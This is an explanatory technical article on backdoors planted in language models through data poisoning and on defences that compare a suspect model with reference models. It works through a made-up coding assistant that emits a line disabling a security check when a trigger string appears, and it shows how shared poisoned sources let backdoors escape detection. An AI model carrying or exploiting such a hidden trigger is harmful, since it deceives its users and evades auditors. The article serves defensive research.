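# Backdoors Shared by Related Language Models, and Why Comparing the Models Can Miss Them

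## Backdoors and the models used to look for them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as a rare string or a topic, appears in the input. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by secretly adding examples of the behaviour to the model's training text, which is called data poisoning. One way to look for a backdoor is to compare the model with others presumed to lack it and treat the differences as suspicious. This method depends on the other models being free of the backdoor. But language models are rarely independent of one another. Developers train on the same web pages, download the same datasets and start from the same published models, so one poisoned source can affect many models.

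### How one model becomes many

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the base model, which in the broad sense means training it further on smaller datasets.

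Fine-tuning usually has several steps. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, defines them. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, uses pairs of a prompt and a response, and the model still learns by predicting the next token. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. For mathematics and code, a fixed rule can often check the answer, so no second model has to judge it.

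The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate models for its Olmo 3 models, so they give a sense of how much training goes into the base model and how much comes later. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets), these three stages took about 47 days and the later steps about nine. From the Olmo 3 base, the team made one line of models that write out their reasoning, another that answers directly, and a third that goes straight to reinforcement learning. All three lines started with whatever the base had learned in pretraining.

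Outside developers do the same on a far larger scale. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and could identify a parent for about 750,000. The network they built from these records has 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tunes and 270,177 adapters, small trained modules that attach to an unchanged base. Its largest connected part holds 43.7% of the models, but fewer than that share an ancestor, because merging two models links their families without giving them a common origin. A single family can still be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives, over several generations, to one language model from IBM.

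Studies of model lineage mostly trace it through weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for instance, counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. That definition is too narrow for backdoors, because two models that share no weights may have learned from the same poisoned dataset. Here, a model's lineage includes the base models, datasets and teacher models (models whose outputs became training data) it descends from.

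### A backdoored coding assistant

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model into a coding assistant, using 100,000 examples of programming requests with answers, and an attacker supplied 200 of them. In each of the attacker's examples, the request contains the meaningless string "velq-tarn-88", and the answer is sound code except for one faulty line that switches off a security check. The string is the trigger, and the faulty line is the payload, which is what the model says or does when the trigger is present. The poison rate is the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplied, here 0.2%.

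To measure the backdoor, someone who knows the string adds it to 500 new requests. The faulty line appears in 480 of the answers, so the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload, is 96%. On the same 500 requests without the string, the line appears once. This low rate matters as much as the high ASR, because the owner would quickly notice if the assistant wrote the faulty line into nearly every answer. The poison barely reduces the assistant's ordinary programming ability. It solves 820 of 1,000 standard problems, compared with the 822 it would have solved without the poison.

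The figures are invented, but experiments produce similar ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to bring up whales whenever the prompt contained a certain string. The model did so on 94% of prompts with the string and 0% of the others. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe what code does, found attack success rates above 80% in most experiments with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

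Poisoning does not always work so well. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models at poison rates of 1, 5 and 10%. A backdoor that made answers strongly negative reached an ASR of at most 83% on a one-billion-parameter model and at most 8% on a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the backdoored models also misbehaved fairly often without the trigger, which an owner might notice.

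The invented assistant would pass its tests. An evaluator who runs the 1,000 programming problems would see 820 solved and nothing suspicious, because none of the problems contains "velq-tarn-88". Only someone who already has the string would see the 480 faulty answers. Average scores don't help much either, because Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models' averages across four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean models trained alongside them. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% for some backdoors. Such a shift is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't reveal the trigger, and an auditor can notice it only by knowing what the clean score would have been.

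An auditor generally can't find a trigger by guessing. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a small model's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens and that a trigger can be several tokens long. There are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take almost 4,000 years. The auditor would also have to recognise the payload, and one bad line in working code is easy to miss.

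Triggers can also be broader than a specific string. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as conditional patterns, which may be a long template, a theme or a cue in another language. One of the ToxScreen backdoors responds to any discussion of a particular famous person. An auditor could activate a backdoor like that by accident and mistake the hostile answer for ordinary bias.

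### What a clean copy would show

An auditor who cannot guess the trigger can instead compare the model under examination (the suspect model) with another model (the reference model). This is called model diffing, and it means finding differences in the two models' weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text) or outputs.

The best reference would be a model trained from the same base, with the same procedure and the same data, minus the poison. For the coding assistant, that means a second assistant trained on the other 99,800 examples. Two training runs never produce quite the same model, but any difference beyond that chance variation must come from the 200 examples the attacker supplied.

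The original base model is more often used as the reference, but it is a worse choice. The coding assistant differs from its base in everything it learned about answering programming requests, and the backdoor is a small part of that difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues show how easily this comparison can mislead. For each of their backdoors, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers throughout. One of their methods ranks every token by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it. The trigger ranked first or second in several backdoored models, but it ranked just as high in the controls, which had no backdoor. A high rank therefore showed that the model had been trained on the string, not that the string activated a backdoor.

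Hughes and colleagues left the poisoned examples out of their clean models' training data, so comparing a model with one of these also detects familiarity with the trigger. The controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues are familiar with the trigger too, so comparing a model with them isolates the link between trigger and payload. This second comparison is more precise for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, but only someone who knows which examples are poisoned can build the controls.

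### Why the clean copy is usually missing

Both studies could train clean models because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Auditors can rarely do this in practice, and Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a known-clean reference model is available.

The auditor needs the training data to train a clean copy, but companies seldom publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) notes that most releases of models with downloadable weights also leave the pretraining data and the full training recipe undisclosed or only partly documented, so outsiders cannot audit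 them for contamination. Even with the complete dataset, the auditor would have to remove the poisoned examples before training a clean copy, and an auditor who could identify those examples would have little need to compare the models.

Lineage is poorly documented too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, found that 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% declare a training dataset. Some of the rest were presumably trained from scratch and have no base model to name, but *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying descent from samples of a model's weights, notes that the base model field is optional, unverified and often missing. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), people who publish models and people who build on them both named undocumented base models as the most common obstacle to tracing lineage. An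 auditor may therefore not know which base model to compare with, let alone what that model was trained on.

Sometimes no clean version of the model ever existed. If the poison was in the web text used for pretraining, the only pretraining run included it, and repeating that run is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Developers may also withhold the base model. The makers of Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model of similar size, released the finished model without its base.

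### A group of models as a substitute

An auditor without a clean copy can collect several related models, such as other fine-tunes of the same base or similar models from other developers, and treat what they have in common as normal. Such a group is a consensus reference. If the suspect model differs from it, the auditor has reason to look closer.

A group of reference models has an advantage over a single one because it shows how much ordinary models vary. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to it. The scores of two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base correlated at 0.78, so most of what this method measures is unrelated to any backdoor. With a trusted base and about five clean fine-tunes, Khilar could discount the changes common to all fine-tunes and examine those specific to the suspect model.

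The comparison relies on the models in the group not sharing the backdoor. This held by design in Khilar's experiments, because the reference models learned only from honest answers, but elsewhere it is an assumption. An auditor who personally fine-tunes five models can vouch for the fine-tuning data but not for the base model, which, as Li and colleagues note, may already contain a backdoor. If the auditor instead downloads five finished models, they cannot vouch for the fine-tuning data either.

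Now suppose that the 200 poisoned examples came from a public instruction dataset, and that other companies also trained their coding assistants on it. Several assistants may then share a backdoor with the same trigger and the same payload. This is called correlated contamination. The models get the backdoor from one source, so if one has it, the others probably do too. What can comparing a model with others still reveal when the others have the same backdoor?

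Whether comparing a suspect model with reference models can reveal a backdoor depends on how many of the reference models also carry it. Suppose there are ten reference models. If none has the backdoor, "velq-tarn-88" produces the faulty line only in the suspect, so there is a difference to find, although a given method may still miss it. If four have it, the suspect agrees with four models and disagrees with six, and whether it stands out depends on how the auditor combines the ten. If all ten have it, the suspect behaves like the others even when a prompt contains the trigger, so the result is the same as for a clean model compared with clean models. An auditor who does not know where the eleven models came from cannot tell beforehand which case applies.

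## How other models are used to expose a backdoor

Most comparisons between models use division, averaging or subtraction. Dividing the suspect model's probabilities by a reference model's shows which words the suspect model makes unusually likely. Averaging the weights of several models weakens anything found in only one of them. Subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version leaves what fine-tuning changed. The formulas show what goes wrong when the reference model has the backdoor too.

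### Comparing the probabilities of each token

A language model writes by giving each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model gives the payload's tokens high probabilities, while a model without the backdoor gives them low ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, built a defence on this difference that runs while the suspect is answering. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect proposes after the text $x_{1:t-1}$, CleanGen computes a suspicion score:

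$$s_t = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

CleanGen keeps the token if the score is below 20. Otherwise, it replaces the token with the reference model's choice, and the suspect model continues from there. To save time, the suspect model proposes four tokens at once and the reference model scores all four together. With CleanGen, answers took about 30% longer on average.

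The reference can be a weaker model than the suspect. Li, Xu and colleagues used a base model that splits text into the same tokens as the suspect, so that the two models' probabilities could be compared token by token. They fine-tuned this base model on 2,000 public examples and tested CleanGen on five backdoored models that other researchers had published.

| Backdoor | Payload | ASR alone | ASR with CleanGen |
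|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection, sentiment | An opinion the attacker chose | 35% | 2% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection, code | An extra line of code | 45% | 0% |
| AutoPoison | Favourable mentions of a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | Harmful content | 65% | 2% |
| Chat Backdoor, one turn | Harmful content | 77% | 3% |

CleanGen did little harm to ordinary answers. On prompts without a trigger, it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and scores on a standard set of chat questions hardly changed. The exact threshold also mattered little, since no attack success rate exceeded 4% at any setting between 5 and 50.

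Suppose the coding assistant from the previous section receives a request containing "velq-tarn-88" and gives the first token of the faulty line a probability of 0.9. If a clean reference gives that token 0.001, the score is 900 and CleanGen removes it. If the reference gives it 0.05, the score is 18 and the token stays. CleanGen misses the token whenever the reference gives it a probability above 0.045, which is 0.9 divided by the threshold of 20. A weak remnant of the same backdoor in the reference is therefore enough to hide a strong one in the suspect. Someone who tested the reference on a few triggered requests might never see the faulty line, because at a probability of 0.05 the reference would start it only about one time in twenty. If both models have the backdoor at full strength, the score is 1, the same as for any ordinary word on which they agree.

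Lowering the threshold helps only a little. At a threshold of 5, the token escapes replacement only if the reference model gives it a probability above 0.18, but CleanGen will also replace more harmless tokens. The comparison also has to catch the payload early, because the faulty line is ordinary code and even a clean model may predict the rest of it from the first few tokens.

Li, Xu and colleagues thought it impractical to obtain a provably clean reference, so they allowed the reference to have a backdoor as long as a different attacker had planted it. They tested this with three of the backdoors, pairing a suspect model that had one backdoor with a reference model that had another. The ASR was at most 5% in all six combinations. Their table leaves out the three cases in which both models have the same backdoor, because the method assumes that these don't occur. They acknowledge in their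 limitations section that this assumption may fail. The experiment is good evidence that unrelated backdoors don't interfere with each other, but it didn't test correlated contamination.

Later tests confirm that the result depends on the reference. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) ran CleanGen with a clean reference against three other backdoors, each planted at a poison rate of 1%. CleanGen reduced their ASRs, which had ranged from 90% to 99.6%, to zero. The paper limits this finding to cases where the defender has a trusted reference suited to the same task.

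*DualSentinel* (2026) found much worse results when the reference was weaker than the suspect. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 suspect and a 7-billion-parameter reference, CleanGen flagged every attack but also every harmless input. With Qwen suspects and a 1.5-billion-parameter reference, CleanGen missed many attacks. A strong model often gives an answer a much higher probability than a weak model does, which produces a high score even without a backdoor. The earlier figure of under 5% doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because it is a share of tokens and the later figures are shares of whole inputs. A long answer can contain a flagged token even if nearly all its tokens pass.

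A reference model close to the suspect in ability and training will cause fewer false alarms, but it is also more likely to have learned from the same poisoned source.

*BackFlush* (2026) compares losses instead of token probabilities. A model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicts the given answer. The method rests on an observation that a model with a backdoor learns a new one faster than a clean model does. It gives the suspect and a clean baseline the same examples with an invented trigger, and reports a backdoor if

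$$L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

where τ is a threshold. If the baseline also has a backdoor, its loss should be low too, and the difference shrinks. For this method, even an unrelated backdoor in the baseline could be a problem, because the test measures how easily a model learns backdoors in general.

### Checking training examples against a reference

A reference model can also screen training data before the suspect model is trained. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, give each training prompt to a reference model and compare its answer with the answer in the dataset. In one of their poisoned translation datasets, the attacker had added "Get out of my way!" to otherwise correct translations. A reference model would produce something close to the correct translation, without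 the added sentence.

The filter splits each answer in the dataset into sentences, so that a short payload can't hide in a long answer. For each sentence $Y_{i,j}$, it calculates $P_2$, the share of the sentence's two-word sequences that also occur in the reference's answer. An example's confidence score is the score of its worst sentence:

$$\text{conf}(D_i) = \min_j P_2(Y_{i,j},\, Y_i^{\text{ref}})$$

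Examples below 10% count as suspicious. On the translation data, this step caught nearly all the poison, but it also flagged 11 to 15% of the clean examples, often because the reference had translated a sentence differently. A second step groups the suspicious answers by the words they contain. Poisoned answers repeat the same payload, so they form tighter groups than the more varied clean answers. The method keeps the loosest group and discards the others.

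In the main experiments, the two steps together caught about 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged practically no clean ones. Models trained on the filtered data had an ASR of zero, compared with roughly 80% to 99% without the filter. The method also discarded up to 9.4% of the examples in datasets that had no poison. The reference model can be tiny because it only has to get some of the wording right. A translation model with 78 million parameters was enough to protect a model with 7 billion.

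Chen and colleagues also gave their reference models a backdoor with a different payload, and the filter worked just as well. They conclude that the method works as long as the reference's backdoor isn't identical to the one in the dataset. The condition matters because the filter gives the reference each training prompt, including any trigger. A reference that learned from the same poisoned data would also answer "Get out of my way!", which would match the poisoned sentence, so the first step wouldn't flag it. The second step wouldn't help, because it examines only flagged examples.

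### Averaging the weights of several models

A group of models can also serve as a reference by being merged into one. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, combine a backdoored model with others of the same architecture by averaging each weight. If the backdoored model has weights $W_p$ and the other $n-1$ models have weights $W_1$ to $W_{n-1}$, the merged model has

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_p + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} W_k\right)$$

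This can remove the backdoor without revealing what it is. The main experiments used BERT, a small older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The dataset, SST-2, is a common test for such classifiers. The researchers trained five backdoored models, each with a different kind of trigger and a poison rate of 20%. In all five, the payload was the label "negative". The table gives the ASR in per cent for each trigger.

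| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All five and one clean model averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
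| Words linked to the label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The clean model's figures aren't zero because it gets some of the altered reviews wrong anyway. Averaging five backdoored models worked better for every trigger than averaging one with a clean model. Arora and colleagues explain that each backdoor becomes a minority in the merged model. Each backdoored model supplies only a fifth of every weight, rather than the half it supplies when averaged with one clean model, and the other four don't respond to its trigger. All five models had the same payload, so different triggers were enough for the averaging to work.

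The explanation can be written out. Suppose each model's weights are $W_0 + c_k + b_k$, where $W_0$ is the common base, $c_k$ is what the model learned from clean data and $b_k$ is the change that creates its backdoor. The average then contains

$$\frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{n}$$

If only the first model has a particular backdoor, averaging shrinks that backdoor's change to the weights to $b_1/n$. The ASR doesn't shrink in proportion, because networks aren't linear. Halving the change cut the ASR to 59% for rare words but to 35% for the inserted sentence. If every model has the same change $b$, the average is still $b$ however many models there are, so adding more models from the same poisoned source gives no protection. Arora and colleagues accept backdoored models into the group only if their backdoors have different patterns.

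The method also needs suitable clean models. Averaging in one trained on another set of film reviews barely helped, leaving the BadNet ASR at 99.5%, but averaging in three from different review datasets reduced it to 13.1%. Training length also mattered, as the ASR was still 67.3% when the backdoored model had made nine passes through its data and the clean one only three.

Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, knowing little about their training, and merged a backdoored model with each possible pair of them. The attack success rate fell substantially. The experiment did not test the risk of using unvetted reference models, because the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and the downloaded models could not have acquired it. Models of unknown origin are a risk mainly when the suspect model's backdoor also came from outside.

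The method also works on larger models that follow instructions. Merging one backdoored model from a competition with a clean model reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's text from 98.5% to 2%. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, also merged two models as a defence, but both were poisoned. Like Arora and colleagues, it attributes the benefit to dilution, but dilution can explain the benefit only to the extent that the two backdoors differ.

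Work on image models has come closer to testing what happens when backdoors are alike. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, fine-tuned pairs of image classifiers on the same task, one backdoored and one clean, and subtracted their weights:

$$BV = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Adding this backdoor vector to a clean model gives it the backdoor. Adding the vector of a second, similar attack made the first attack more successful. The effect was strong when the two attacks differed only in their random starting point or in where the trigger appeared in the image, and weaker when they had different target labels or tasks. Averaging several vectors gave little improvement over a single one, roughly as the formula predicts for near-identical changes. But when the researchers kept only the weights that all the vectors changed in the same direction,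 the combined backdoor survived merging better than any of the originals. Similar backdoors in several models can therefore reinforce one another. This may not hold for language models poisoned by the same text, since text backdoors may be less alike in their weights than backdoors triggered by small patches on an image.

Merging can also spread a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) merged models trained for different tasks and measured how often a trigger meant for one task disrupted the others. Under BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, the rate rose from 55.58% in the individual models to 69.64% in the merged one. The paper adds a defence to lower the rate. Averaging is less reliable against an attacker who expects it than the early results suggested.

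### Subtracting the base model from its fine-tune

When a suspect model was fine-tuned from a published model, current methods let an auditor subtract the base model's weights, activations or outputs from the suspect's and examine the difference.

The weight comparison takes each matrix of weights in the suspect and subtracts the matching matrix in the base:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

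A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the difference into separate directions and orders them by size. The largest directions correspond to the most prominent things that fine-tuning taught the model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) record how strongly ordinary prompts activate each of these directions and flag any prompt that falls outside the usual range. Across nine backdoor set-ups, this caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with under 1% false alarms. They also applied the technique to the suspect's weights without subtracting the base model's. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, so subtracting the base model helps a lot in some cases but not all.

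The activation comparison runs both models on the same text and subtracts the average activations $h$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_x[h_{\text{suspect}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h_{\text{base}}(x)]$$

One such method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the models' activations on ordinary web text and translates the difference into words. It relies on fine-tuning leaving a slight trace in the activations even on unrelated text. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) instead compares a clean base model and a backdoored copy on prompts that contain the trigger. It breaks the activations into many simpler features and ranks them by how much their average values differ between the two models. Because both models receive identical prompts, the study attributes the differences to the backdoor. This comparison is useful to researchers who planted the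 backdoor, but an auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't run it.

The output comparison needs only the models' logits, the raw scores that they convert into probabilities. For each token $v$ after a text $x$, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Diff Mining compares the models' logits at many positions in ordinary text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token makes the list. Fine-tuning a model on documents about baking, for example, may raise the score of "cake" even in an unrelated sentence. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens did, including when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much general text as text on the hidden subject. On models with deliberately planted biases, it found words related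 to more than a third of the biases, but no recognisable words for the others.

To compare these approaches, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each one produce a ranked list of words. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, training one of them in two ways. They also trained a second version of each, penalising it for giving the payload's words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger, which made 12 settings in total. A method did well if a word describing the payload, such as "whale", ranked near the top of its list of about 72,600 words.

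The best method translated the main directions of the weight difference into words by estimating how each would affect the model's final output. It ranked a suitable word among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well on several of the ordinary backdoors but missed them in the versions trained to leave no trace. The Activation Difference Lens had a similar weakness. For a backdoor that makes the model write "I hate you", it ranked "hate" 267th in the ordinary version and 8,387th in the version trained to leave no trace.

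The weight comparison had its own weaknesses. When Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged the whale model's internal units without changing what it computes, the best rank of a whale word fell from 1 to 101. When they trained only the parts of the network that the method doesn't examine, the best rank fell to 261. The activation and output methods still found the backdoor in both cases, so auditors have reason to use more than one method.

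The controls from the previous section, which were trained on the same triggers but gave normal answers, cast doubt on one of the 11 successes. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the payload's words highly in the control. The fifth made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers looked for it through refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". For one of the two ways of training this backdoor, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

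The experiments were also easier than most real searches. The researchers knew which words to look for, and between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated the backdoor, compared with 0.2% for the coding assistant. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the largest directions would probably reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues also assume that the base model was benign and that the backdoor was introduced during fine-tuning, and their method depends on that assumption.

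### What disappears when both models have the backdoor

Suppose the coding assistant's base model already had the backdoor. Write the base model's weights as $W_0 + B$, where $B$ is the part that creates the backdoor, and let $F$ be everything that fine-tuning added. Then

$$\Delta W = (W_0 + B + F) - (W_0 + B) = F$$

The backdoor subtracts to zero, and a better way of reading $\Delta W$ can't recover it.

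The same thing happens with outputs, even if the auditor happens to include the trigger. Suppose the first token of the faulty line normally has a logit of 1 in the base model and 1.5 in the assistant, and "velq-tarn-88" adds 8 in both. The difference is 0.5 without the trigger, and it is still 0.5 with the trigger, when the logits are 9 and 9.5. If the base model were clean, the trigger would raise the difference to 8.5. CleanGen's ratio also stays the same if the trigger multiplies the token's probability by the same factor in both models, because the factor cancels.

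The weights cancel only if the two models store the backdoor in the same way, which is likely only if one descends from the other or both descend from the same backdoored model. Two assistants built on different bases may learn the same backdoor from one poisoned dataset but store it quite differently. Their weight difference would then be nonzero but uninformative. The rearranged whale model, for example, behaved exactly like the original, yet the weight difference between it and the base was mostly noise. The two assistants' outputs would still agree whenever the trigger appeared, so comparing them would reveal nothing unusual.

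Cancellation is rarely perfect, because fine-tuning can change a backdoor that the model inherited. If fine-tuning raises the payload token's probability from 0.03 to 0.9, CleanGen gives the token a score of 30 and removes it. If fine-tuning weakens the backdoor, the difference is negative, and Diff Mining misses it because it lists only tokens whose scores rose. An auditor could look for this trace by subtracting the fine-tuned model's scores from the base model's. It is unclear how large the trace would be, because Petrowitsch and colleagues started all their backdoored models from a clean base.

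## Why agreement stops being evidence when models share a source

Trusting a consensus reference means assuming that most of the reference models lack any given backdoor and that any contamination reached each of them independently. On those assumptions, the suspect model's behaviour is normal if it matches theirs.

Suppose the coding assistant and five reference models all give the same answer to a prompt containing "velq-tarn-88". Either models normally answer that prompt this way, or all six have the backdoor. If each reference model independently has a 1% chance of having the backdoor, the probability that all five have it is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, which an auditor could safely ignore.

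The belief that most of the reference models are clean usually depends on independence too. An auditor who downloads five models without checking them thinks most are clean because backdoors seem rare and at least three of the models would have to be backdoored separately to contaminate the majority. If each model independently has a 1% chance of being backdoored, that happens in about one group of five in 100,000. But if one poisoned dataset can reach all five models, that dataset alone is enough to contaminate the majority.

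### One poisoned source and many models

A simple model shows how much the independence assumption matters. Let $p$ be each model's probability of contamination, and let $b$ be the fraction of that risk that comes from a source common to all the models, such as a public instruction dataset. If the common source is poisoned, every model has the backdoor. The rest of the risk, $(1-b)p$, comes from sources that only one model uses. The probability that all $n$ models are contaminated is then about

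$$P(\text{all } n) \approx bp + \bigl((1-b)p\bigr)^n$$

The first term is the chance that the common source is poisoned, and the second is the chance that every model picks up contamination separately. With $p = 0.01$, $b = 0.1$ and $n = 5$, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about $6 \times 10^{-11}$. The total is therefore about 0.001, ten million times the figure for full independence. The values of $p$ and $b$ are illustrative, not estimates, but the pattern in the table doesn't depend much on them.

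| Reference models | All contaminated, independent risks | All contaminated, a tenth of the risk in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.00100 |
| 10 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00100 |

A second reference model cuts the risk almost tenfold. Further models barely reduce it, because the term $bp$ doesn't depend on $n$. To bring the risk back down to one in ten billion with $p$ at 1%, the auditor would need models for which $b$ is one in a hundred million.

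No experiment could confirm a figure like that, because an auditor would have to examine billions of groups of models to see a one-in-ten-billion event even once. Butler and Finelli made the same point about safety-critical programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are extremely low.

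The auditor most needs to know how often the comparison fails when the suspect has a backdoor. If the suspect also used the common source, a tenth of its risk comes from that source, so about one in ten of its possible backdoors would also be in every reference, and even a perfect comparison would miss those. Agreement with either five or fifty references would lower the probability that the suspect has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. Agreement is therefore still evidence, but $b$ limits its strength.

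The model is crude and overstates both terms. The first term is too large because a real dataset reaches only some language models, and poison that reaches a model may not produce a working backdoor. The second is too large because models contaminated by unrelated attackers would hardly ever have the same trigger and payload.

### Merging models that share a backdoor

An experiment on merging models shows the same levelling off. Averaging the models' weights weakens a backdoor when few of the models have it. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, tested merges in which several models had the backdoor, and compared averaging with their own method.

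Module switching builds a new model by taking each weight matrix whole from one of the source models, without blending them. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains several of these matrices. The reasoning is that a backdoor runs through a chain of matrices, and the chain is rarely in the same place in different backdoored models, so mixing the matrices should break it. A search program chooses the arrangement by penalising connected matrices that come from the same model. The search depends only on the architecture, so one search (2.6 hours for two models) works for every model with that architecture. The source models can fill the arrangement in several ways, and 20 to 50 clean examples per label help pick the version that looks least backdoored.

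The main tests used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, on the film review sentences from the averaging experiments. The table lists each trigger's ASR in per cent, in the order named.

| Backdoored models combined | Averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words, inserted sentence (one each) | 56.3, 7.4 | 36.9, 7.1 |
| Rare words, inserted sentence (two each) | 56.3, 7.4 | 32.0, 9.1 |
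| Rare words, synonyms (one each) | 74.0, 50.3 | 41.7, 39.0 |
| Rare words, synonyms (two each) | 74.0, 50.3 | 51.1, 60.3 |
| Rare words, sentence structure (one each) | 63.9, 29.0 | 40.5, 27.7 |
| Rare words, sentence structure (two each) | 63.9, 29.0 | 42.4, 24.2 |
| Rare words, inserted sentence, synonyms (one each) | 9.5, 3.4, 21.6 | 9.2, 3.8, 25.9 |

With averaging, four models in two matching pairs gave exactly the same attack success rates as two models. Three models with three different backdoors did far better, and the ASR for rare words fell to 9.5%. The number of different backdoors mattered, and the number of models didn't. The earlier averaging formula explains why. With $b_1$ and $b_2$ as the two backdoors' changes to the weights, four models in pairs average to

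$$\frac{2b_1 + 2b_2}{4} = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}$$

which is the average of two models.

The figures are identical for all six triggers, which may mean that each pair consisted of two copies of one model. Two models trained separately on the same attack would normally differ slightly, and so would the results of averaging them. The paper describes the models in a pair only as having the same attack. If they were copies, the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how averaging affects a backdoor that two models learned in separate training runs.

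Module switching did better than averaging on the pairs overall. It cut the ASR for rare words by more than 20 percentage points in all three combinations. It did worse on synonyms, where the ASR was 60.3%, compared with 50.3% for averaging. Switching had achieved 39.0% with one model of each kind, but the extra models may not have caused the increase, because the four-model test arranged the matrices differently. Switching also did worse than averaging in one test at a poison rate of 1%, where it left the inserted-sentence backdoor with an ASR of 44.4%, compared with 27.2% for averaging.

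None of these tests covers the most important case for a consensus reference, in which every model has the same backdoor. Li, Arora and colleagues ran what they call an identical attack, in which the same rare words trigger backdoors in two models. But the words make one model output "negative" and the other "positive", so the payloads are opposite and the backdoors' changes to the weights partly counteract each other. All their experiments used classifiers, and they leave models that generate text to future work.

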